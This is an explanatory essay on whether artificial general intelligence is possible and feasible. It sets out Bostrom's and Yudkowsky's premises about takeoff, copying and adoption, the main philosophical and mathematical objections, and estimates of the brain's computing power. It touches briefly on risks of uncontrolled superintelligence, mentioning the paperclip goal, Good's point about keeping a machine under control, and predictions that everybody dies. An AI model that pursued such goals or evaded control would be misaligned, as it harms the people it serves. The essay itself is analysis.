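# The case that artificial general intelligence can be built and could spread quickly, and the case against

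## What do Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have argued since the late 1990s that people can build one. They also argue that, once built, such systems could improve and multiply fast enough to transform the world for humans and other species. Critics dispute every step of the argument. Some hold that no machine could ever think in the relevant sense. Others accept that one could, but doubt that it would improve, multiply or enter the economy nearly as fast as the two men describe.

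### General intelligence, agents and superintelligence

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain general intelligence by contrast with Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could not play checkers, let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery. Most animals are similarly limited. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to do the other's work, while a human can learn both by watching. General intelligence, as they use the term, is the capacity to become competent in new domains, including ones that neither evolution nor design provided for. People have walked on the Moon, for example, though their ancestors never had to survive in a vacuum. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether human intelligence is fully general, since people are better at some cognitive tasks than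 at others. But they claim that it applies far more widely than the intelligence of other animals, and that the AI programs of their time were narrow in a similar way to those animals.

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in the level of ability they require. For some it is that of an ordinary adult, and for others that of the top 10% of skilled adults. Many exclude physical work.

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing a series of actions, rather than only answering single questions. A system can have agency with little generality, or the reverse. Deep Blue's programmers could not store a good reply to every possible chess position, and if they had stored only the moves they themselves thought good, the machine would have played no better than they did. So they built it to search for moves that tend to lead to a win, which meant they could no longer predict what it would play.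 This search made Deep Blue an agent of a kind, but only in chess. A system that answered any single question on any subject, and did nothing else, would have plenty of generality but hardly any agency.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence, the level above AGI, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open whether such an intellect is conscious and whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no single person can, but they are not single intellects, and they are worse than one human at many things, such as holding a conversation. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in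 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) adds that a general superintelligence would be capable of initiative and of making its own plans, so people should think of it as an autonomous agent and not merely as a tool.

### How the claim developed

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the question its modern form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought some imaginable digital computer could do well at this game. He forecast only how well machines would pass for people in conversation, expecting that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

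In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

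In a 1998 paper, Bostrom outlined a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of supercomputers, and argued that neuroscientists would soon understand how brains learn well enough for programmers to copy the method. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

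In a 2003 paper, Bostrom listed ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies: it would speed up progress in every other field, it would be easy to copy, it might emerge suddenly, and its motives need not resemble human ones. His now-famous example of the last point was a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Yudkowsky (2008) set out his own version in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In a draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein when it should make them think of humans as opposed to mice. He says the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. On this view, anyone who pictures advanced AI as a very clever professor will badly underestimate it, for good and for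 ill. Late in 2008 he argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast machines could improve themselves. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Two books then brought the argument to the general public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is its fullest academic statement and includes a simple equation for the speed of improvement. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states their conclusion.

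### The argument in six premises

When the economist Bryan Caplan doubted that hostile AI was a danger, Yudkowsky gave him a list of statements and asked which he denied. It began with the claims that intelligence can serve almost any goal and that a machine need not hate people to harm them. Caplan (2016) replied point by point, and immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The wider case about AGI and its spread can be broken into separate claims in the same way.

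1. **Nothing in principle prevents a machine from having general intelligence.** Bostrom's definition of superintelligence builds this in, since it allows an intellect to run on any suitable material.
2. **People can build AGI with means they have or can attain.** Bostrom's 1998 paper rests this on faster hardware together with learning methods borrowed from the brain.
3. **Its abilities could then grow fast.** Getting from present machines to human level looks much harder to Bostrom than getting from there to superintelligence, so that the final stage might take "days rather than years". A later paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes two opposing pressures: every improvement helps machines to find more improvements, but the easiest ones come first.
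4. **Its copies could multiply fast.** An AI could duplicate itself in the time it takes to copy its software, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, and the copy would be mature from the start and could begin copying at once. If hardware set no limit, the population could double in minutes or hours.
5. **People and firms could put it to use fast.** Each step towards superintelligence brings large economic payoffs, Bostrom argued in 1998. He mentioned better drugs, relief from boring or dangerous jobs, entertainment, and a strong military motive, and he saw no natural point along the way at which opponents could call a halt.
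6. **The effects on humans and other species would be large.** Humans have used their intelligence to carve mountains, tame rivers, farm deserts and, without meaning to, change the climate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer that a more powerful intelligence could have correspondingly larger consequences.

The sixth premise concerns only the size of the effects. Whether they are good or bad depends on what the machines aim at and who controls them. Predicting what an AI will do from its abilities alone is what Yudkowsky calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but this does not mean the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, because nobody has shown that the machine would have that goal. Likewise, showing that AI could cure diseases or wipe out humanity does not show that it will.

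### Three senses of "spread"

Premises 3, 4 and 5 are all claims that something spreads fast, but they concern different processes with different bottlenecks. People don't usually distinguish them in ordinary conversation.

Takeoff is the growth of machine ability from roughly human level to superintelligence. A laboratory might have a single machine that does AI research about as well as the staff. If it spends a month improving its own program and can then solve problems in ways that nobody on the staff can follow, a takeoff has occurred, even though there is still only one machine and it has no customers. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, calls the process "soft" if it takes years or decades and "hard" if it is faster. A takeoff could be soft because the learning method needs more computing power than the hardware can supply, or because the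 machine has to learn from events in the outside world that it cannot speed up.

Replication means running more copies of an existing system. Suppose the laboratory leaves its machine unchanged and buys hardware for a thousand more. It now has the equivalent of a thousand extra researchers, none cleverer than the first. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but every copy needs hardware to run on, so the supply of chips and electricity limits replication. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that this limit might not constrain replication much at the critical moment, because if the software arrives after decades of progress in hardware, there may be a glut of computers ready to run it.

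Diffusion is the uptake and productive use of a technology by people, firms and governments. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give an example, made to discuss fairness, that also illustrates diffusion. A bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. If the whole industry bought the same software, the technology would have diffused widely without the program learning to do anything except judge mortgages. The limits on diffusion are mostly human: budgets, habits, laws, trust and the work of reorganising jobs around a new tool.

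Separating the three processes shows which premises can be true or false independently of the others. Attainability (2) implies possibility (1), because anything people can build is possible. But AGI might be possible and still be too expensive or too difficult to build for centuries. Building AGI also does not imply anything about speed. The first general machine might fill a warehouse, learn no faster than a child and cost more to run than the people it replaced. Premises 1 and 2 would then be true, while 3, 4 and 5 might stay false for decades.

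AI systems can be copied and adopted quickly without being generally intelligent. Copies of today's chatbots could be in use in every office in the world even if the chatbots fell well short of AGI. Showing that today's systems lack generality therefore does not establish how quickly they will spread, nor does their number of users show that they are general.

On Yudkowsky's view, an AI takeoff might transform the world before most firms have found much use for AI. He has said he mainly expects the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until the moment everybody dies, with no period of visibly explosive growth first.

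### Where the two authors part

Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree on most of the premises, and both take a sudden takeoff seriously. They differ in how much their arguments depend on it and in what they expect to happen afterwards.

Yudkowsky has long considered a sudden intelligence explosion the most likely kind. In the years around his debate with Hanson, he expected a fast, local jump in the ability of one AI project, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He was at first more reserved about the outcome. In the 2010 paper, he and his colleagues declined to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because if the outcome were fixed there would be no point in trying to change it. By 2025 he thought disaster was close to certain if anyone built superintelligence with anything like present methods. His argument also no longer depended on speed. In *Will AI cross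 critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, he and Soares call very fast self-improvement "decently likely" but say their conclusion requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, however long that takes.

Bostrom tends to give ranges. *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). He thought an explosive takeoff more likely than a gradual one, but he did not rule out the slower kinds. He also weighs benefits against risks. In 2003 he wrote that a superintelligence could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering, and that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what it provided. But he warned that its makers might give it the wrong goal,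 or a goal that served only themselves.

Bostrom's comparison of the risks depended on the order in which technologies arrive. If superintelligence is feasible, he reasoned, people will probably build it sooner or later, and will have to take that gamble whatever they do about other dangers. If advanced nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both it and, later, superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can help with nanotechnology and much else. Bostrom concluded that to minimise the overall risk, people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", and he returned to the same trade-off in 2026 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares start from largely the same premises but draw almost the opposite practical lesson. They argue that because nobody knows how near the critical thresholds are, humanity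 must react before AI is even a little better than every human at every mental task.

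## Is there any reason in principle why a machine could not be generally intelligent?

The main argument that a machine could be generally intelligent starts from the human brain, which is a generally intelligent physical system. Given enough memory and time, a computer can simulate physical processes as accurately as anyone needs. So a computer could reproduce whatever a brain does, including when a person learns a language or plans a journey. The argument does not require anyone to understand intelligence or to have a large enough computer.

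### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put this argument into three premises, so that opponents would have to choose which to deny:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways, and he thinks every organ of the body is one. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and that simulating all of a machine's processes in this way emulates the machine. He also expects people to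 manage this "before long", meaning within centuries, but that is a forecast about engineering, and the question of principle does not depend on it.

An emulation of a brain could be approximate and still be intelligent. Tiny differences can grow quickly in a system like the brain, so an emulation would soon stop matching the original neuron for neuron. But the original brain's activity would also have been different if its owner had slept ten minutes longer, and it would have been no less intelligent. An emulation has to behave like a possible person, which is easier than predicting exactly what a particular person will do.

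Chalmers sorts the best-known critics of AI by the premise each rejects. J. R. Lucas holds that people are more than machines. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose hold that no computational machine can emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block hold that even a successful emulation might have no mind.

Someone who believes, as Descartes did, that a nonphysical mind steers the brain can also deny that the brain is a machine. On this view, a simulation of the neurons would leave out something that affects behaviour. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most important objection left after he has answered the others. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence that a nonphysical mind affects neurons, and he notes that people might be able to emulate or create even a nonphysical process. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

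Ragnar Fjelland (2020) raises another objection to the physical picture in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. He asks how the thought that human thoughts are only the behaviour of nerve cells could be true if that thought is itself only the behaviour of nerve cells. But a physical account of how a belief arises leaves open whether the belief is true. A pocket calculator, for example, works by physical processes alone, and its sums are still correct.

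### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list can prove every truth of arithmetic. For any such set that can express basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence that is true exactly when the axioms cannot prove it. If the axioms are consistent, the sentence is therefore true but unprovable from them.

In 1961, the Oxford philosopher Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Any machine that does arithmetic, he reasoned, corresponds to some system of axioms and rules. A mathematician can construct the Gödel sentence for that system and see that it is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so the mathematician is not that machine. The same reasoning applies to every other machine, and Lucas concluded that the mathematician is not a machine at all. Penrose, a mathematical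 physicist, developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. He inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can carry out, and he looked for it in quantum physics.

The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the Gödel sentence is true. She knows this only if she knows that the system is consistent. Otherwise she knows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. If the system described everything that goes on in her own brain, she would have no way to check its consistency. Human mathematicians also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so it is odd to compare them only with perfectly consistent machines. Turing made the related point in his 1950 paper that people had shown that every particular machine has limits but had only asserted that the human intellect has none.

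Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, the brain would still be a mechanical system, though one that relies on unusual quantum processes, and that engineers could try to build artificial systems that use the same processes. Penrose's argument would therefore rule out AGI on ordinary computers but not on other hardware.

*Paradigms for computation*, a forum post on how impossibility theorems can mislead, treated the growing mathematical ability of computers as a sign that Lucas and Penrose were wrong, but said it was too early to declare this. AI systems now prove theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because the sentences he constructed are unprovable in one particular system, and such sentences rarely come up in ordinary mathematical work.

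### The Chinese room

In a thought experiment published in 1980, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by their shape, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

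Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Critics respond that a man running the program in his head might host a second understanding that he cannot access, and philosophers are still arguing about it.

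In 1981, Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some fixed length. It would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up replies, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. The stored replies would not fit in the observable universe. The example concerns what "intelligent" means, and is little evidence about machines that anyone could build.

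Neither man claims that machines cannot think. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes Searle's remark that our bodies, including our brains, are machines. Searle held that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that an artificial system would need equivalent causal powers to do the same. He said that a simulated brain need not understand anything, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet.

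A simulated calculation, unlike a simulated storm, produces the same output as a real one. Rapaport thinks much the same is true of cognition in general, because it works with information. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining intelligence, for his purposes, in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

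Searle begins his Chinese room thought experiment by granting that the room answers as well as a person does, and the argument about AGI and its spread requires nothing more. If the room produced a working design for a weapon, the weapon would be just as dangerous to the people it was used against whether or not the room, or anyone in it, understood the design. Understanding would matter a great deal to whether the machines themselves can suffer or flourish, but that is a separate question from whether they can be built.

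### Tacit knowledge and the body

Dreyfus criticised the AI of the 1960s, when programmers tried to write intelligence down as explicit rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words. Fjelland illustrates this with an example from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in which a cyclist stays upright by steering through a series of small curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and knowing it would not help them ride. Experts who try to state the rules behind their skill usually describe a beginner's version of it, so a program built from those rules would perform like a beginner.

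Neural networks got round this problem by learning from examples. Fjelland concedes this for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Strong Go players often cannot say why a position is good, but AlphaGo learned to judge positions without anyone having to explain it. Fjelland tries to save Dreyfus's conclusion by narrowing the claim. He argues that Go belongs to an idealised world of fixed rules, while human intelligence belongs to the everyday world of bodies, upbringing and culture. He concludes that computers will never acquire human intelligence because they "are not in the world".

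The first of his two main reasons concerns causes. To find out whether A causes B, someone has to change A and see what happens to B, as the physician John Snow did when he sealed a London water pump during a cholera epidemic. Noticing that A and B occur together is not enough, and programs that only look for correlations go wrong in predictable ways. In 2013, Google's system for tracking influenza from internet searches reported twice as many visits to the doctor as the official figures, partly because it had learned to detect searches that were common in winter but unrelated to influenza.

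This is a fair criticism of systems that only look for patterns in stored data, but a computer need not be limited to that. AlphaGo improved by playing moves against earlier versions of itself and seeing the results, which is intervention, though only within a game. A computer connected to laboratory equipment can also change one condition and measure the effect.

Fjelland's other reason concerns understanding people. He borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients keep getting worse. Many have nightmares and believe that people are watching them and mean them harm. The psychiatrist's office turns out to be in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Fjelland argues that the patients' surroundings explain their state, not their brain chemistry. He is right, but a reader who has never been near a camp learns the decisive fact from one sentence. The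 story shows that context matters, but to support Fjelland's conclusion it would also have to show that a machine cannot obtain or use that context.

His evidence from chatbots is out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a five-time winner of a yearly prize for the most human-like program, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It gave a sensible answer but called the question dumb, and then could not explain why. Present-day chatbots handle that kind of exchange easily.

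The emulation argument is even harder for Dreyfus to answer. An emulation of an adult's brain would retain the effects of that person's childhood and culture, and its makers could connect it to a robot body. Chalmers adds that Dreyfus accepted that the brain might be mechanical, as long as it does not work by following symbolic rules.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the broader claim, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, just as a perpetual motion machine is impossible for physical ones. In Rapaport's reconstruction, they argue that the brain is a complex system and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do, and they hold that no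 such model of a complex system is possible.

They call a system complex, roughly, if its behaviour depends on a long history, not only on its last step or two, and if averaging over space and time loses essential information about it. Turbulent flow is one of their simplest examples. They argue that approximate models of such systems fail because small errors grow exponentially.

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith infer "nobody could do this" from "nobody knows how to do this". Some things can be proved mathematically impossible. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. He did so by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of that kind. They admit that new mathematics might help, but rule it out on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman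 and Werner Heisenberg, who thought a revolution on the necessary scale would not come.

They also ask for more than AGI needs. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. It does not have to copy any particular person, so the growth of small errors matters no more here than it did for the emulated brain. People get by in a complex world with partial and often mistaken models of it. Rapaport cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that models have to leave most things out, because anyone who tried to take in everything could not act. Engineers have also long built things whose behaviour they cannot model exactly, including steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves give as examples of complex systems.

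Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately in any given conversation, but language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they say that such models have no intelligence because they merely compute the likeliest sequence of symbols, without understanding their prompts or their own replies. This objection, like Searle's, doesn't explain how the models can hold these conversations, and it doesn't answer the argument about what machines can do in practice.

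### A proof that learning is intractable

A more technical challenge comes from researchers who accept that the mind is a kind of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues grant that human-level AI is possible in principle, but claim to prove that it is infeasible in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour in them, free of errors, and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. For each situation *s* there is a set *B*ₛ of behaviours that a human might show, out of a larger set *B* of all possible behaviours. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

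Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program's response is human-like. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, a guesser succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do better by a margin ε(*n*), where *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The standard is very low, since she doesn't have to succeed every time either, only with a probability that is not negligible in the same sense.

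The proof links her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which almost all computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

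Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could feed it the pairs from the puzzle, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. They could repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, the perfect predictor must exist; otherwise, it must not. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since no efficient solution exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the learning method doesn't exist either, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

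Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. In their informal description, the data come from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on the pairs in the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no efficient method learns from every possible source of data, which computer scientists already knew.

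Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out a computer learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, which it can obviously do. Every step of the proof still goes through if "human behaviour" is replaced with "whether a picture is darker or lighter than average grey". Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure; for example, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. Repairing the proof would require defining the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and showing that this particular distribution is hard to learn.

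One might argue that human behaviour is intractable to learn because people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption, whose results are extremely hard to predict. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but we would learn nothing interesting about human intelligence from that. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and nobody else has proved it either.

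Even a repaired proof would not cover two routes to AGI. First, Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people, while AGI as defined here has to match or exceed them at cognitive tasks, which a machine might do in ways no human would. Second, she learns about people only by sampling their behaviour, while brain emulation would use information about the brain itself.

The theorem still gives some reason not to be overconfident. The existence of a program with human abilities does not guarantee that training will find it, so its existence alone does not make AGI inevitable.

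### No free lunch, and an ideal agent

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a related result, that no learning method is better on average than any other when every possible problem counts equally. He and William Macready extended it to search the following year, and the results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a learner has seen the correct label, 0 or 1, for seven of the eight possible strings of three bits, and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit what it has seen, one giving the last string a 0 and the other a 1. Every way of guessing is right half the time when averaged over all possible rules.

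People are subject to the same theorem, yet they learn, because the world has regularities and their brains favour certain patterns over others. Computer scientists call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which are unusually easy to train on natural images because their biases suit them. Whether some bias would suit the whole range of human tasks depends on facts about the universe, so pure mathematics cannot settle it. The theorem does rule out a machine that is good at every logically possible problem, but AGI does not have to be that general.

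In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described the nearest thing to such a machine, which he called AIXI. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that might be generating its experience, discards those that conflict with what it has observed so far, and weights each of the rest by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. It avoids the no-free-lunch result because it gives simpler worlds more weight instead of counting all possible worlds equally.

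Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and Turing's result means no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs below a certain length and running time, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length. At 300 bits, very short for a program, there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe. Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published a much rougher approximation in 2011 that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man. AIXI is also not ideal in every respect, because its weights depend on the programming language its designer picks. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make it behave badly indefinitely.

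AIXI is useful because it gives general intelligence a precise meaning without mentioning brains or consciousness. It provides no evidence that anyone can build AGI, because it doesn't include a method for building one. Its uncomputability is not an argument against AGI either, because humans are generally intelligent without computing it.

### What each objection would rule out

| Objection | What it would rule out, if sound |
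|---|---|
| Nonphysical processes that nobody can reproduce | AGI |
| Lucas on Gödel's theorem | AGI, if the missing human ability is part of general intelligence |
| Fjelland on being in the world | AGI |
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | AGI |
| Searle's Chinese room and Block's stored conversations | Inferring understanding or real intelligence from behaviour alone |
| Landgrebe and Smith on language models | Understanding in those models |
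| Penrose on Gödel's theorem | AGI on ordinary computers |
| Dreyfus on tacit knowledge | AGI made from explicit rules |
| van Rooij and colleagues on learning | Human-like AI made by learning from samples of behaviour |
| No free lunch | A learner that needs no inductive bias |
| The uncomputability of AIXI | An exact AIXI |

If AGI is impossible, there must be some cognitive task that people can do and no artificial system ever will. Critics have struggled to identify one. Fjelland chose everyday conversation, as did Landgrebe and Smith, and machines have since become good at it. A critic can always name a harder task, and may eventually name one that machines never master, but none of these arguments gives a good reason to expect that. Dualism, unlike the other arguments, does not depend on any particular task. It would need evidence that something nonphysical alters what neurons do, and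 so far there is very little.

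## Do the brain and evolution show that it can be built?

The human brain and its evolution suggest that AGI is feasible in practice as well as possible in principle, because it may not need an impossibly large computer or a program too hard to find. The brain fits inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not need unlimited resources. Evolution produced the brain without foresight, so the design may not be very hard to find.

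### Counting the brain's operations

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying four numbers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons (a 1 followed by 11 zeros, or a hundred billion). Each has about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. About 100 signals a second cross each synapse, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits of information:

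10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

His result was roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detected above the noise, which makes many of their signals redundant.

The roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from the retina, whose work computers could already do. Like the retina, robot vision programs detect edges. Moravec took the computation those programs needed, scaled it up from the retina to the whole brain, and got 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1,000 for each neuron. Bostrom saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the rest of the brain, and used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate.

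In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOP) a computer performs each second.

Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the signals between brain cells in enough detail to reproduce what a brain can do. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his summary for Open Philanthropy, which employed him, gives the calculation. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Bostrom had assumed a firing rate at least a hundred times higher. With Carlsmith's rate, Bostrom's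 calculation gives between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵, much nearer to Moravec's estimate.

Carlsmith next used Moravec's method, which is less reliable than it looks. The retina does more than detect edges, such as anticipating motion and signaling that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec estimated. Scaling up from a retina to a brain is also uncertain, because the brain is a thousand to a million times bigger depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Across that range, Moravec's retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and the figure from the newer networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

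The third method uses physics to set a ceiling. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannperform no more operations a second than that. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling. He also mentions a method based on how much information the brain's parts send each other, but he did not examine it closely.

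Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10 per cent likely that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum may be far lower. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 will be enough, but a better design might need only half as many.

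### Hardware without software

By this standard, the hardware exists. When Carlsmith wrote, a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. The largest AI data centre listed in *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the site can perform about 1.5 × 10²¹, more than the level Carlsmith thought the brain was unlikely to exceed.

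A computer also has to store its data and move it quickly enough to keep the processors busy. Memory has often been a tighter limit than speed, though Bostrom expected it to be no harder to supply. Eugene Izhikevich's very large brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths. He did not have room to store them, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. The same problem affects AI models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that the performance of chips running these models can improve by much more than their FLOP/s.

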